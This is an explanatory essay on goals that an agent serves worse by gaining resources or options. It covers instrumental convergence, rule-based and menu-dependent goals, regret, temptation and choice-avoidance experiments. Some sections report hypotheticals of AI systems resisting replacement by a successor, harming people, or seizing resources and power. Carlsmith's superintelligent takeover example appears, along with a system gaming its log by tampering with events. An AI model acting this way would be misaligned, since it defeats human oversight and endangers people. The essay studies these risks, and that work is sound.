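# Goals that an agent serves worse by gaining resources or options

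## Why more options usually do no harm, and when they can

Most goals are easier to meet with more money, time, tools or freedom to choose, but a few are not. Inheriting a house does not help someone keep a vow of poverty, and a windfall works against someone who wants to be no richer than the neighbours. Such goals are *power-averse*, meaning that the best result an agent can achieve gets worse when the agent gains resources or options. They appear in economics, moral philosophy and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. They also bear on a dispute about whether capable AI agents would seek power whatever their final goals were.

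People usually presume that gaining resources or options does no harm, and a very short argument supports this. In any exception, some step of that argument must fail, so the exceptions can be sorted by which step fails.

### Goals, option sets and power

Decision theorists represent a goal by a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher when the outcome meets the goal better. Agents are rarely sure what their acts will lead to, so they choose between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rational agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

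In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power using a decision tree that starts from the agent's current position and branches at its own choices and at chance events. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice point, and each strategy yields one lottery over final outcomes. The set of these lotteries is the agent's *option set*. In the simplest of Tarsney's senses, one position gives more *power* than another if its option set contains everything in the other's and more. For example, a woman with a bicycle and a car has more power than she would with only the bicycle. The definition does not rank having only a car against having only a bicycle, and Tarsney grants that most real choices are more like this, because they open some possibilities and close others.

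Let S be the smaller option set, S′ the larger one, and V the highest expected utility in a set. Every lottery in S is also in S′, including the best one, so V(S′) ≥ V(S). For example, an agent with options worth 3, 5 and 8 gets 8. If it gains an option worth 1, it still gets 8, and if it gains one worth 9, it gets 9. Tarsney's theorems on how many possible goals favour power start from this result.

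Extending the argument from options to resources requires a further claim, that resources add options most agents can use. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues for this with the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games, which would still benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies drives, and expects agents to act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. It holds that a few means, including survival and resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that with mature technology, time, space, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wants just 32 paperclips could use extra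 resources to check repeatedly that it has really made 32.

The larger-set argument is so short that it may seem trivial, and Gallow raises this worry in *Instrumental Divergence*. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then more power is valuable by definition, but only in the sense in which cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his definition never mentions the agent's ends, so his results are elementary but not empty. That seems right as far as it goes, but the argument still relies on "without cost" in its premises, which may not hold in a given case.

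### What the argument assumes

The number attached to a lottery has to stay the same whichever option set the lottery belongs to. This holds if the goal is *outcome-based*, meaning that it depends only on how the world turns out and not on who caused it or what else was possible. Tarsney assumes this by having his agent rank positions on one fixed scale, whatever alternatives it currently faces. People often don't rank things this way. *Making Suicide an Option* (2009) retells the philosopher David Velleman's example of a man who would most like to stay at home. Once someone invites him to dinner, he can stay at home only by turning the invitation down, which he likes a good deal less than staying at home uninvited.

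One could rescue the argument by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "at home, uninvited" and "at home, having refused" count as different outcomes. The invitation then replaces the first with the second instead of adding to the set. Gallow favours detailed descriptions for a related reason. Real agents can have desires about which choice they make, so a realistic model should record the choice as part of the outcome. The man is worse off under either description, but under the more detailed one his set never grew, so we can't say that a larger set harmed him.

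The next premise is *free disposal*, which means that the agent can leave an extra resource or option unused without being worse off for it. A gain in resources enlarges the option set only if this premise holds. If an agent with 12 units of something can live as though it had 2, the larger holding includes every option the smaller one offers. Otherwise, the two holdings offer different options. Electricity is economists' stock example of a good without free disposal. Stopping a large power plant is expensive, so operators sometimes pay customers to take the power.

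Options can fail the test too, since even ignoring one may take work. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky points out that an unbeatable chess program would need just one line of code if the winning move were its only legal one. Each additional legal move requires more computation. Gallow also mentions the effort of deliberation, and adds that having more options than other people may cause resentment.

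Resentment is one way the last premise, that nobody reacts to the agent's having the option, can fail. Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, argues that a right to euthanasia would harm some patients even if they used it wisely. *Authenticity and Enhancement*, a post on an Oxford University blog, reports his comparison with duelling. Where duels are legal, a man who is challenged may do better to accept than to lose face, but he would have done better still if nobody could have challenged him. Similarly, a patient who may choose to die may feel obliged to justify going on living, especially when care is a burden on the family. Velleman does not weigh this harm against the case for the right, and he draws no final conclusion about the right. The possibility of such harm is enough to show that the larger-set argument needs its last premise.

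The duel differs from cases where extra wealth seems to hurt its owner but the owner can avoid the harm by discarding some of it. Suppose Alice owns 20 units of one good and Bob owns 10 of another. For certain tastes, trade at market prices leaves Alice with 4 units of her own good and 2 of Bob's, because her large stock lowers its price so much that 16 units buy only 2. If she destroys half her stock before the market opens, she ends up with 5 of each. Her extra wealth hurts her only if she brings all of it to market, and since she can destroy some first, the best outcome she can reach has not worsened. The duellist can't avoid the harm this way, because the challenger reacts to his having the option, whatever he does with it.

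The one who reacts may also be the agent's own later self. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has given it 100 paperclips if it will hand 1 back at the end, and none if it won't. Before that choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Otherwise, it learns what the prediction was.

If the agent learns the prediction, its later self will see that keeping the last paperclip leaves it one better off whatever the prediction was. So it will keep the paperclip, the predictor will have foreseen this, and the agent will end with nothing. If it doesn't learn the prediction, handing back the paperclip is evidence of a favorable prediction, and an agent that decides by such evidence will hand it back, ending with 100 − 1 − 90 = 9. Such an agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid free information. If it could bind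 itself to a plan, it would keep the 90, hand back the 1 and finish with 99.

Tarsney's trees exclude such cases because the chances in them are fixed in advance and the agent is certain that it will keep its utility function and go on maximising it. Temptation is an everyday version of the problem. Yudkowsky, for example, reports ordering dessert quickly and then putting the menu away.

### No use, not worth the price, or harmful

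An agent may turn down resources for reasons unrelated to a power-averse goal. It may have no use for more, it may judge that getting more isn't worth what it would have to give up, or having more may harm it. These cases can look alike to an observer.

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to hoard resources or improve its own mind, and doing either would delay the delivery. But if a stranger left spare parts in its garage, the agent would have no use for them, and the delivery would go no worse.

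Gaining resources also does no harm to an agent for whom they have diminishing but still positive value. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems towards the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1 and is about 0.99995 at $1,000, so gaining everything else in the universe would add less than 0.00005. The agent would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. But utility always rises with wealth, so another million dollars would still leave the agent very slightly better off.

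Whether a gain would help an agent is separate from whether it is worth what the agent must give up to get it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He concludes that "this would help the agent" does not imply "the agent will pursue it". Neither man would be worse off if he received the money honestly and without giving anything up. We can therefore test whether a goal is power-averse by supposing that the agent is simply given the gain, and checking whether the best it can then do is worse than before. Thorstad also remarks that most people find the prospect of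 ruling the world unappealing, and not just because they expect to fail. They may be averse to the power itself, or they may have judged that getting it would require too much of them.

Gallow's other agent wants only to die and can do so at once. It is a counterexample to the idea that staying alive is useful for every goal, but it's a weaker case of power-aversion than it looks. The agent can leave extra money or tools unused, and they would help if dying were difficult. A backup system that restored it after every shutdown would harm it. Most agents would count that system as a gain, but it would prevent the only outcome this one wants. Tarsney treats survival as an increase in power because a living agent can get whatever a dead one gets simply by doing nothing, though he admits that this is a slight idealisation. The idealisation fails for an agent that wants to be dead, because doing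 nothing would leave it alive.

Bostrom's own exceptions cover all three attitudes, though he does not sort them this way. In a note he asks why a superintelligent agent without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, find that developing it would take too many resources, fear that it would threaten the agent's own future stability, or be bound by an earlier commitment. Or it might have "some final value that requires abstention". Only in this last case does the goal itself conflict with the gain. Elsewhere he allows that an agent may want not to know certain facts. He also notes that the standard result that information never has negative value assumes that knowledge does not matter for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into one's mind. Bostrom's phrase "almost any goal" therefore allows for exceptions, but he leaves open how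 many there are.

### Two units and ten more

Suppose an agent holds 2 units of an all-purpose resource and someone offers it 10 more. It can refuse them, accept them and leave them unused, or accept and use them. Each unit used makes one unit of output. An agent that wants output gets 2 if it refuses the new units or leaves them idle, and 12 if it uses everything, so the offer can only help. Agents with other goals can lose, and the loss can occur at different points.

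| Where the loss enters | A goal for which it does | What still gets the agent its old result |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 10 | Never use more than 2 units | Holding them unused |
| Holding the 10 | Own no more than 5 units | Refusing them, or discarding them later |
| Acquiring the 10 | Never accept a gift | Refusing them |
| Having the offer | Live on 2 units because there was nothing more to be had | Nothing |

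Suppose an agent has 2 units of a resource and is offered 10 more. If it must not use more than 2, its goal is not power-averse so long as storage is free, because its best result is the same with 12 units as with 2. If it must not own more than 5, it is worse off only if the 10 arrive without its consent and it cannot get rid of them. If it must never accept a gift, accepting the units violates its goal even if it then discards them, but the offer does it no harm, and neither would 10 units that arrived without its accepting them. Only an agent that wants to live on 2 units because nothing more is available loses as soon as the offer is made, whatever it then does.

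Each premise excludes a different class of goals that an agent could serve worse by gaining resources or options. A goal that is not outcome-based may depend on what the agent does, as with the rule against accepting gifts, or on what else it could have done, as with the wish to have no alternative. Free disposal can fail because of the goal as well as because of storage costs. For example, an agent may want the world to stay as it would have been without it. Leaving ten units unused in its shed does not make them harmless, because they are still missing from somewhere else.

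Harm that comes from other people's reactions is harder to attribute to the goal. If the offer prompts a neighbour to get 20 units, an agent that wants to be the richest in the street is worse off, even with 12 units. But if the 10 units attract a thief who takes all 12, an agent with a goal as ordinary as output may be worse off too. In that case the situation causes the harm, and the same agent would welcome the same offer in a safer neighbourhood.

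## Goals that forbid or penalise the agent's own acts

Some goals are *act-referring*, meaning that they depend on what the agent itself does. For example, someone who has sworn never to accept a gift need not mind other people accepting them, and you could not tell from a full list of who owns what whether that person had kept the oath. Moral rules are the most familiar goals of this kind. An agent with the right rules would often leave power alone, but refusing power because of a rule is different from being worse off with it, and a few rules even give an agent a reason to want more power.

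### Not killing and preventing killings

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them, whatever good would come of it. These limits, which he called *side constraints*, forbid a person to do something even to prevent others from doing more of the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a killer, W, who is about to murder three people. A can stop W only by killing a fourth person, B, who has provoked nobody. Nozick holds that A must not kill B, because they are all separate people and what the three would gain does not make up for what B would lose, even though three deaths may be worse than one. He left open whether the constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

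Nozick contrasted this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", whose followers would want as few violations as possible, whoever commits them. They would kill B. They would also have much more use for power, because anyone who wants fewer killings in the world can use police, money and influence, and will rarely have enough of them. Someone whose only aim is never to kill can achieve it by doing nothing, so more power would not help her, though it would not harm her either.

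### Writing a rule as a utility function

Such rules are easier to compare with goals about outcomes when both are put in the same form. Moral philosophers do this by *consequentializing*, which means restating a moral theory so that it ranks acts by their outcomes. James Dreier's version counts whatever features of an act are morally relevant in the theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, it outweighs everything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible theory. The outcome must then cover the whole history, including the act itself, and not just what the act causes.

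Simply treating broken promises as bad does not give us a side constraint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from each breaking one. If broken promises are bad whoever breaks them, Abe should break his, since one is fewer than two. To forbid this, Abe's ranking has to treat his own promises differently from theirs. We can write it as

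u(h) = g(h) − c·n(h)

where h is a complete history, g(h) is how well it serves the agent's other aims, n(h) is the number of times the agent itself breaks the rule, and c is the penalty for each breach. Ignoring g, Abe gets −c if he breaks his promise and 0 if he keeps it, so he keeps it. If n counted everybody's broken promises, he would get −c for breaking his and −2c for keeping it, and he would break it.

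It also matters which of the agent's acts n counts. As written, n covers Abe's whole life, so he would break one promise today to keep himself from breaking two tomorrow. D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that philosophers disagree about whether this is right. Some think we have a duty to minimise our own violations over time, and others think we may not commit a violation even to prevent more of our own. To get the stricter rule, n would have to count only the act Abe is choosing now. But then his utility function would change from one day to the next, and Tarsney's results assume that it stays the same.

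Consequentializing has limits. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) proves that a theory is consequentialist, on his definition, if and only if it meets three conditions. It must give everybody the same ranking of histories, and it must always leave at least one option permissible. It must also satisfy dominance, which means that if it permits x and forbids y when both are available, it never permits y while x is available.

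Under side constraints, different agents should rank histories differently. I should prefer the history in which you violate a right and I don't, and you should prefer the reverse. This is a serious problem for the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise, but not for decision theory, where each agent has its own utility function.

Absolute rules can clash and leave someone with no permissible option. A utility function still ranks one of the options as least bad, but it can't represent all of them as wrong. Dreier replies that theories with such clashes are implausible. Another proposal is to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option ranks below another, but no utility function can assign numbers that match this ranking.

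Dominance excludes rules that depend on what else is available. For example, a rule might permit any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best available act. With options worth 100, 80 and 60, the 80 is permissible. If an option worth 120 replaces the 60, the 80 becomes wrong but the 100 remains permissible. An agent that maximised a fixed value assigned to each act could not reproduce both verdicts, because it would have to rank the 80 and the 100 equally in the first case and the 100 higher in the second.

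A ban on the agent's own acts does not have this problem, so the formula can represent it. But the fact that the formula can represent a goal tells us little about an agent, because we can fit any behaviour with a function that gives 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does and 0 to every other history. This matters for Alex Turner's count of how many goals over action histories favour power.

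When histories include the agent's acts, the goal assigns each one a fixed number, so the larger-set argument applies again. Under some rules, gaining resources can still hurt the agent by removing a history it could otherwise have had.

### Rules against acquiring

Suppose again that the agent has 2 units and is offered 10 more, but now it wants output and loses c for accepting a gift. It gets 2 if it refuses and 12 − c if it accepts, so it refuses when c is 15 but accepts when c is 4, ending up with 8. If accepting is banned outright, it refuses any offer. It never ends up with less than 2 in these cases, so the goal is still not power-averse.

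A large enough gain can also outweigh a fixed penalty. With c at 15, the agent would refuse 10 units but accept 20, because 22 − 15 is 7. If the penalty were 1.5 for each unit, the agent would refuse every offer, because each unit would add more to the penalty than to the gain. Someone who wanted the rule to hold against very large offers would therefore need a penalty that grows with the gain, or an absolute ban.

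Many moral rules allow exceptions if the benefit or the compensation is large enough. On the moderate views that D'Alessandro describes, it is wrong to kill one person to save one, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. In a chapter on compensation, Nozick lets people cross some of the boundaries set by rights without the victim's consent, if they pay the victim enough to make up for the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this is hard to reconcile with his claim that people are inviolable. Allowing compensation also makes resources more useful to someone tempted to cross a boundary, because the rich can pay for more crossings.

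Another weakness of these goals is that they don't cover resources the agent gains without acting. If the 10 units turn up overnight, the agent has 12 and no penalty, though it would have refused the same units if they had been offered.

We could close the gap by counting keeping the units as accepting them. The agent must then return them or incur the penalty. If c is 15 and returning the units uses up half a unit, the best the agent can do falls from 2 to 1.5, so the goal is now power-averse. An heir who has taken a vow of poverty may be in this position, since giving away an inherited house takes time and may require a lawyer.

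### Rules against using

An agent with a rule against using power in certain ways can leave extra power unused, just as someone who must never shoot anybody can lock up an inherited rifle. This works as long as the agent is certain to keep the rule.

Suppose instead that each unit an agent holds brings a 1% chance that it will break the rule with that unit, by mistake or because it gives in to temptation. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one breach with n units is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2% with 2 units and about 11% with 12. An agent that cares only about a clean record is worse off with the extra 10 units, because they cut its chance of one from 98% to 89%. An agent that also values output gains 10 from the extra units, so it is worse off only if it counts having breached at all as a loss of more than about 107.

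The loss disappears if the agent can throw the units away without giving anything else up. The loss also depends on the risks being independent. If one moment of weakness would affect everything the agent holds, 12 units may be no more likely to lead to a breach than 2. The agent might also spend some of the new units on safeguards and bring the risk below the original 2%. If a thief steals the rifle and shoots someone, its owner has not broken a rule about her own acts.

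Absolute bans work badly with risks like these. If a breach is infinitely bad, any act with any chance of one is infinitely bad too. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent with an absolute ban on causing it could not act at all, as D’Alessandro observes. The agent could instead minimise the chance of a breach first and consider everything else afterwards. It would then give up all 12 units, and everything it could make with them, for a tiny reduction in risk. It would also want any resource that made a breach less likely.

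A threshold seems more sensible, so that the ban applies only when a breach is likely enough. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose or is innocent. On the threshold view, whether we may shoot depends on how likely he is to be innocent.

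Their objection is that risks that are each below the threshold can add up to one above it. This applies to our agent too. If the threshold is 5% and each unit carries a 1% risk, the agent may take any one unit but not all of them, since six together carry a risk of nearly 6% and twelve about 11%. If it judges each acquisition separately, it can keep acquiring without limit and never violate the ban. D'Alessandro adds that a threshold gives no guidance on choosing between two prohibited acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other everyone.

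### Rules that count omissions

An agent with a rule against causing harm can usually keep it by doing nothing. D'Alessandro discusses an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that starts from the fact that many everyday acts slightly change when children are conceived, and so which people come to exist. Whoever does such an act has partly caused all the harm in those people's lives. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits count for much less than harms, we should therefore do as little as possible. D'Alessandro prefers Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act raises nobody's risk in advance. Whether or not the argument works, an agent could hold vast resources and still keep the rule very well by leaving them idle.

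If the rule counts omissions, the agent can't always keep it by doing nothing. Suppose a woman's rule is never to let anyone drown whom she could have saved. While she can't swim, she can keep the rule by staying on the bank. Once she learns, she may have to jump in. If two people are drowning and she could reach either but not both, she will break the rule whichever one she saves. Learning to swim has made a breach unavoidable, even though it lets her save someone who would have died. It would have served her goal better if she had just wanted fewer people to drown.

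She has lost the history in which she stands on the bank because there is nothing she can do. After the lessons, standing there is a failure to help. She can't get the old history back by ignoring her new skill, because having the skill makes her answerable. She could skip the lessons to stay blameless, but most of us would blame her for that too.

The same thing can happen with resources. Suppose each unit lets the agent prevent one particular harm, and the agent has time to prevent only five. With 2 units, it can prevent two harms and does. With 12, it prevents five and breaks its rule seven times, so its record is worse even though it prevents more harms. This assumes that the rule counts each omission as a separate violation and that the extra units can't provide more time or helpers. If the rule required only as many rescues as the agent could manage altogether, the agent would have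 a clean record in both cases. If the units could provide time or helpers, an agent that already has too many duties might want still more power to meet them.

### Delegates and successors

An agent with a rule against acquiring could set up a trust to acquire things for it, or build a program that has no such rule, and n in the formula would stay at zero. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert 2023) raises a related difficulty about people who leave decisions about harming to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. We judge whether someone may cause harm by asking about rights and duties, but these machines have neither, so they can't breach a duty. If the rule also covers only what a machine's owner does directly, the harm may occur without anyone breaking the rule.

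The obvious repair is to count what an agent's delegates and successors do, but it is unclear which ones to include. D'Alessandro suggests that an AI system might regard a slightly modified version of itself as its future self, as you would the person who wakes up after your brain surgery. An exact duplicate is harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about what happens to a person who splits in two. The system might instead see its successor as another agent for which it is partly responsible, as a parent is for a child.

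The repair also gives the agent a reason to control its successors. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that thinks it wrong to create new people, because every life includes harm and its principles allow harm only for dramatically greater benefits. The AI expects humans to replace it with a close copy that will help them fill the galaxy. If it counts the copy's acts as its own, it has a reason to prevent the replacement. If it wants to minimise its own breaches of its principles over time, it might even prefer killing or disabling the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive to helping create 10²³ or more new people.

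An AI that refused to break any rule along the way could still persuade a small group of leaders to end procreation. It might also acquire much of the world's essential resources by permissible means and refuse to sell them at prices people could afford. A rule against harming people would then have led the AI to seek a great deal of power.

D'Alessandro does not predict that this will happen. The example works only if the AI accepts some unusual conclusions and acts on them without the common sense and social pressure that restrain people with similar views. The example still refutes the idea that a plausible set of harm-averse rules is enough to make an AI safe, which matters now that developers publish rules of conduct for their models.

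### Virtues and the rest of an agent's motives

Perhaps it would be better to give an agent a good character than rules. MacDermott asked about this in April 2025 in *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. If you try to build an AI that maximises human flourishing and get one that maximises something subtly different, the result could be disastrous, because the best way to maximise the wrong thing may be to take over the world first. MacDermott asked whether an AI would have any reason to take over if you had tried to build a loyal friend and got something subtly different. That AI might still pursue outcomes, such as a successful birthday party, but only as part of being the kind of friend it was.

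One commenter replied that power would help with this too, since even an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to others could gain a lot of power and force everyone to be equal. Another answered that the AI would just take the virtuous action rather than optimise for virtue, and the first asked what the difference was. MacDermott thought this was the central question. An agent might work hard now so that it could show more of the virtue later, or it might "just kinda chill" and show it now. The two approaches differ in the same way as Abe's two rules, one about his whole life and the other about his current act.

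Another reply illustrates the difference with a non-moral example, a system that is supposed to record an event in a log. If its goal is to minimise the mismatch between the log and the event, it can succeed by tampering with the event. A system that just writes down what happened has no reason to do that.

Several commenters doubted that a capable agent could work this way. One thought a virtue was more like a procedure than a motive. On this view, you could program a loyal friend with no general tendency to seek power by specifying what to do in each situation, but the work would grow with the number of situations. Someone else objected that virtue in Aristotle's sense includes practical wisdom, which involves foreseeing consequences. Another argued that whatever part of the AI pursued outcomes would still seek power if its tasks were hard enough. Protecting people from other AIs, unlike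 throwing a birthday party, might require taking over the world. MacDermott replied that doing a task in the service of a virtue might limit which actions the AI would consider, but admitted to having no precise definition of a virtue-driven agent, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that to tell whether an agent will seek power, we have to compare its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, using everything it cares about rather than a single motive. In his example, an employee could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how happy she is in her job and how much she fears getting caught. It also depends on how much she minds lying and stealing, which Carlsmith calls her *inhibition*. She might stay honest despite weak inhibition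 because she likes her job, or steal despite stronger inhibition because she wants the money badly enough.

In this comparison, rules about the agent's own acts are mainly inhibitions. They count against what the agent would have to do to get power, not against having it. If every available route involves lying or stealing, rules against those acts can stop the agent from seeking power. But an agent with many routes can look for one that its rules don't cover. Carlsmith considers the extreme case of a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. It could probably find a way compatible enough with its inhibitions, and then even a slight preference for having the power might be enough to make it take over. Such rules are therefore less reliable at keeping an agent from gaining options when it already has many.

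## Goals that only an agent with limited options can meet

A rule about how to act usually lets an agent keep an option as long as it doesn't use it. *Menu-dependent* goals don't allow this, because they depend on which options the agent had as well as on the one it took. The man in Velleman's example who wanted to stay at home uninvited has such a goal.

Under a menu-dependent goal, the value u(x, S) of an option x depends on the set S that the agent chose it from. If S grows, the option that used to be best is still available, but its value may be lower.

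The goals in this section require an agent to have fewer options, but some other goals require more. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a person can fast, as a hunger striker does, only if there is food to refuse, since someone with nothing to eat is simply starving.

### Flexibility and regret

Economists have studied how people choose a menu now when they will pick something from it later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who always consider a set of options at least as good as any part of it. They may prefer two sets together to either alone, because people often don't know yet what they will want.

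Suppose a diner is equally likely to be in either of two moods tomorrow. In the first, beef is worth 4 to her and chicken 1. In the second, beef is worth 2 and chicken 4. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3 to her on average, and one that serves only chicken is worth 2.5. If she can wait to order until she knows her mood, a restaurant with both dishes is worth 4, because she always gets the dish she prefers.

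The dishes and numbers come from Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, where the diner has to order before she knows her mood. If the other dish would have been better, she regrets her order. Her regret is

K × (utility of the best option on the menu − utility of the option she chose)

where K is the strength of her regret, and she values a menu at the highest expected utility minus regret that it offers. At the restaurant with both dishes she orders beef, which is worth 3 on average, but half the time chicken would have been better by 2. The menu is therefore worth 3 − K. However weak her regret, she would rather the restaurant served only beef.

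An added option can do harm even when it is as good as the old one. A bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 5. Suppose she is also offered its mirror image, which pays nothing on heads and 10 on tails. Whichever bet she takes, half the time she gets nothing when she could have had 10. If K is 0.4, this lowers the value to her by 4 each time it happens, or 2 on average, so having both bets is worth only 3. The second bet would have to pay 14 on tails to bring her back to 5.

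In Sarver's model, regret never changes what the agent picks from a menu, because the option with the highest expected utility also has the least expected regret. Her choices from a menu are therefore the same as those of someone who feels no regret. For this reason, Sarver looks for regret in people's choices between menus, where the agent would pay to have the second bet withdrawn.

In other models, regret also affects the final choice. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, describe someone who feels no regret about sticking with a default. Suppose she gets a sure 4 if she does nothing. She would take the first bet if it were the only one on offer, but when both are on offer, each is worth 3 to her, so she does nothing. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, model people who search through options. They find that beyond a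 certain number, each further option makes a person who feels regret worse off.

It is less clear whether she could avoid the harm by refusing the second bet. If she can hand it back before the toss and forget about it, she is back to 5, and her goal is not power-averse. But she may regret handing it back if the coin lands tails. Sarver allows for regret about the choice of menu, and suggests reading his formula as the additional regret from choosing within a menu. If she minds every missed chance equally, however she came to miss it, the offer leaves her 2 worse off as soon as she hears of it.

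Experiments give only limited support to the idea that people generally do worse with more to choose from. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero. Having more options hurt people in some experiments and helped them in others. Most of this research is about shopping, so it is weaker evidence about choices such as careers, where people may have more to regret.

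### Temptation

A person may also prefer a short menu because she doesn't trust her appetite. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger at noon. She may book a table at a vegetarian restaurant, or she may go where both are on the menu and resist. They value a menu A as

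V(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where u is how good each option would be if it were the only one, and v is how tempting it is. Each maximum is taken over the whole menu, so x is the option she ends up choosing and y is the most tempting one.

Suppose salad has utility u = 4 and temptation v = 0, while cake has u = 0 and v = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 4 to the diner. If the restaurant adds cake, she still eats the salad, because u + v is 4 for salad and 3 for cake. But resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 3, to 1. A menu with only cake is worth 0. If the cake had v = 5, she would give in, and the menu with both would also be worth 0.

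Only the most tempting option counts in this formula, so adding ice cream with v = 2 would not make the menu any worse for her. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptations might add up, but say they exclude this to stay close to the standard theory. *Temptation–Driven Preferences* argues that their assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation. If temptations add up, a long menu could be worse for her than the formula implies.

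Earlier models, starting with Robert Strotz's in 1955, treated a tempted person as a series of selves who want different things. The agent in Gallow's story, whose later self keeps the last paperclip, has a related problem. On Strotz's approach, taking away the cake helps the woman's morning self but harms her lunchtime self, who wants it, so we can't simply say she is better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences stay the same all day and she minds the effort of resisting, so she is plainly better off without the cake.

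This still doesn't make having few options her goal. She wants to eat the salad without a struggle, and a short menu is one way to do that. If a pill removed the craving and did nothing else, she would take it, and she would still get her 4 with cake on the menu. The pill would be no use to someone whose goal was to live where there was no cake. Regret is harder to classify. Many people would be glad to lose it, but someone who thinks people ought to mind having missed something better would refuse a pill that stopped her minding.

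### Paying to avoid a choice

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave people a chance to pay for having fewer options. In their first experiment, 40 students each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. Economists call this a dictator game, because the receiver has to accept whatever the other player decides. On average, the dictators chose to give $2.40. The experimenters then offered each dictator $9 to leave the game, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

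A dictator who cared only about how the money was divided should not have accepted the $9. A selfish one could keep all $10 instead, and a generous one could keep $9 and give away the other dollar. Yet 11 of the 40 accepted, including two who had planned to keep everything.

The dictators may have paid a dollar to make sharing impossible. Dana and colleagues considered this explanation, but suspected that the dictators were worried about what the receivers would think. To test this, they compared the ordinary game with a private version, in which the receiver would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment for taking part that day. In the ordinary game 9 of 21 dictators left, compared with only 1 of 24 in the private game. A dictator who just wanted to avoid having the choice had as much reason to leave the private game, so this experiment gives very little evidence of such a wish, although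 the groups were small.

Dana and colleagues propose that a dictator loses a·|e − m|, where m is her gift, e is the gift she thinks the receiver expects, and a is how much she minds the difference. Suppose she has $10, thinks the receiver expects $5, and has an a of 0.5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.50 = 7.50 to her, and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving with $9 is worth the full 9, because the receiver doesn't know about the game and so expects no gift. They compare leaving with crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also cite a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner, in which a caller who sounded Black told white Americans that he had used his last dime to dial a wrong number and needed someone to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he asked.

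DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, looked for the same behaviour in door-to-door fundraising. In 2008 their fundraisers approached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting for a local children's hospital or for a charity from another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed. Given warning, people who enjoy giving should make a point of being at home, while those who give because they find it hard to refuse should be out.

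Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut this share by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving. The flyer with the box reduced the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital (from a base of 7%) and by about 40% for the other charity (from a base of 5%). Nearly all of the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household in the experiment gave by post or online, so the people who avoided the fundraisers were not giving in some other way.

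DellaVigna and colleagues use these results and a related experiment on paid surveys to estimate that refusing in person cost people the equivalent of $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. Half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit, and the average household contacted was worse off by $1.10 and $0.44 respectively. These amounts depend on a model of people's motives, so they are less certain than the counts of opened doors. A flyer might also have made the charity look less deserving, but that would not explain why only the small gifts fell.

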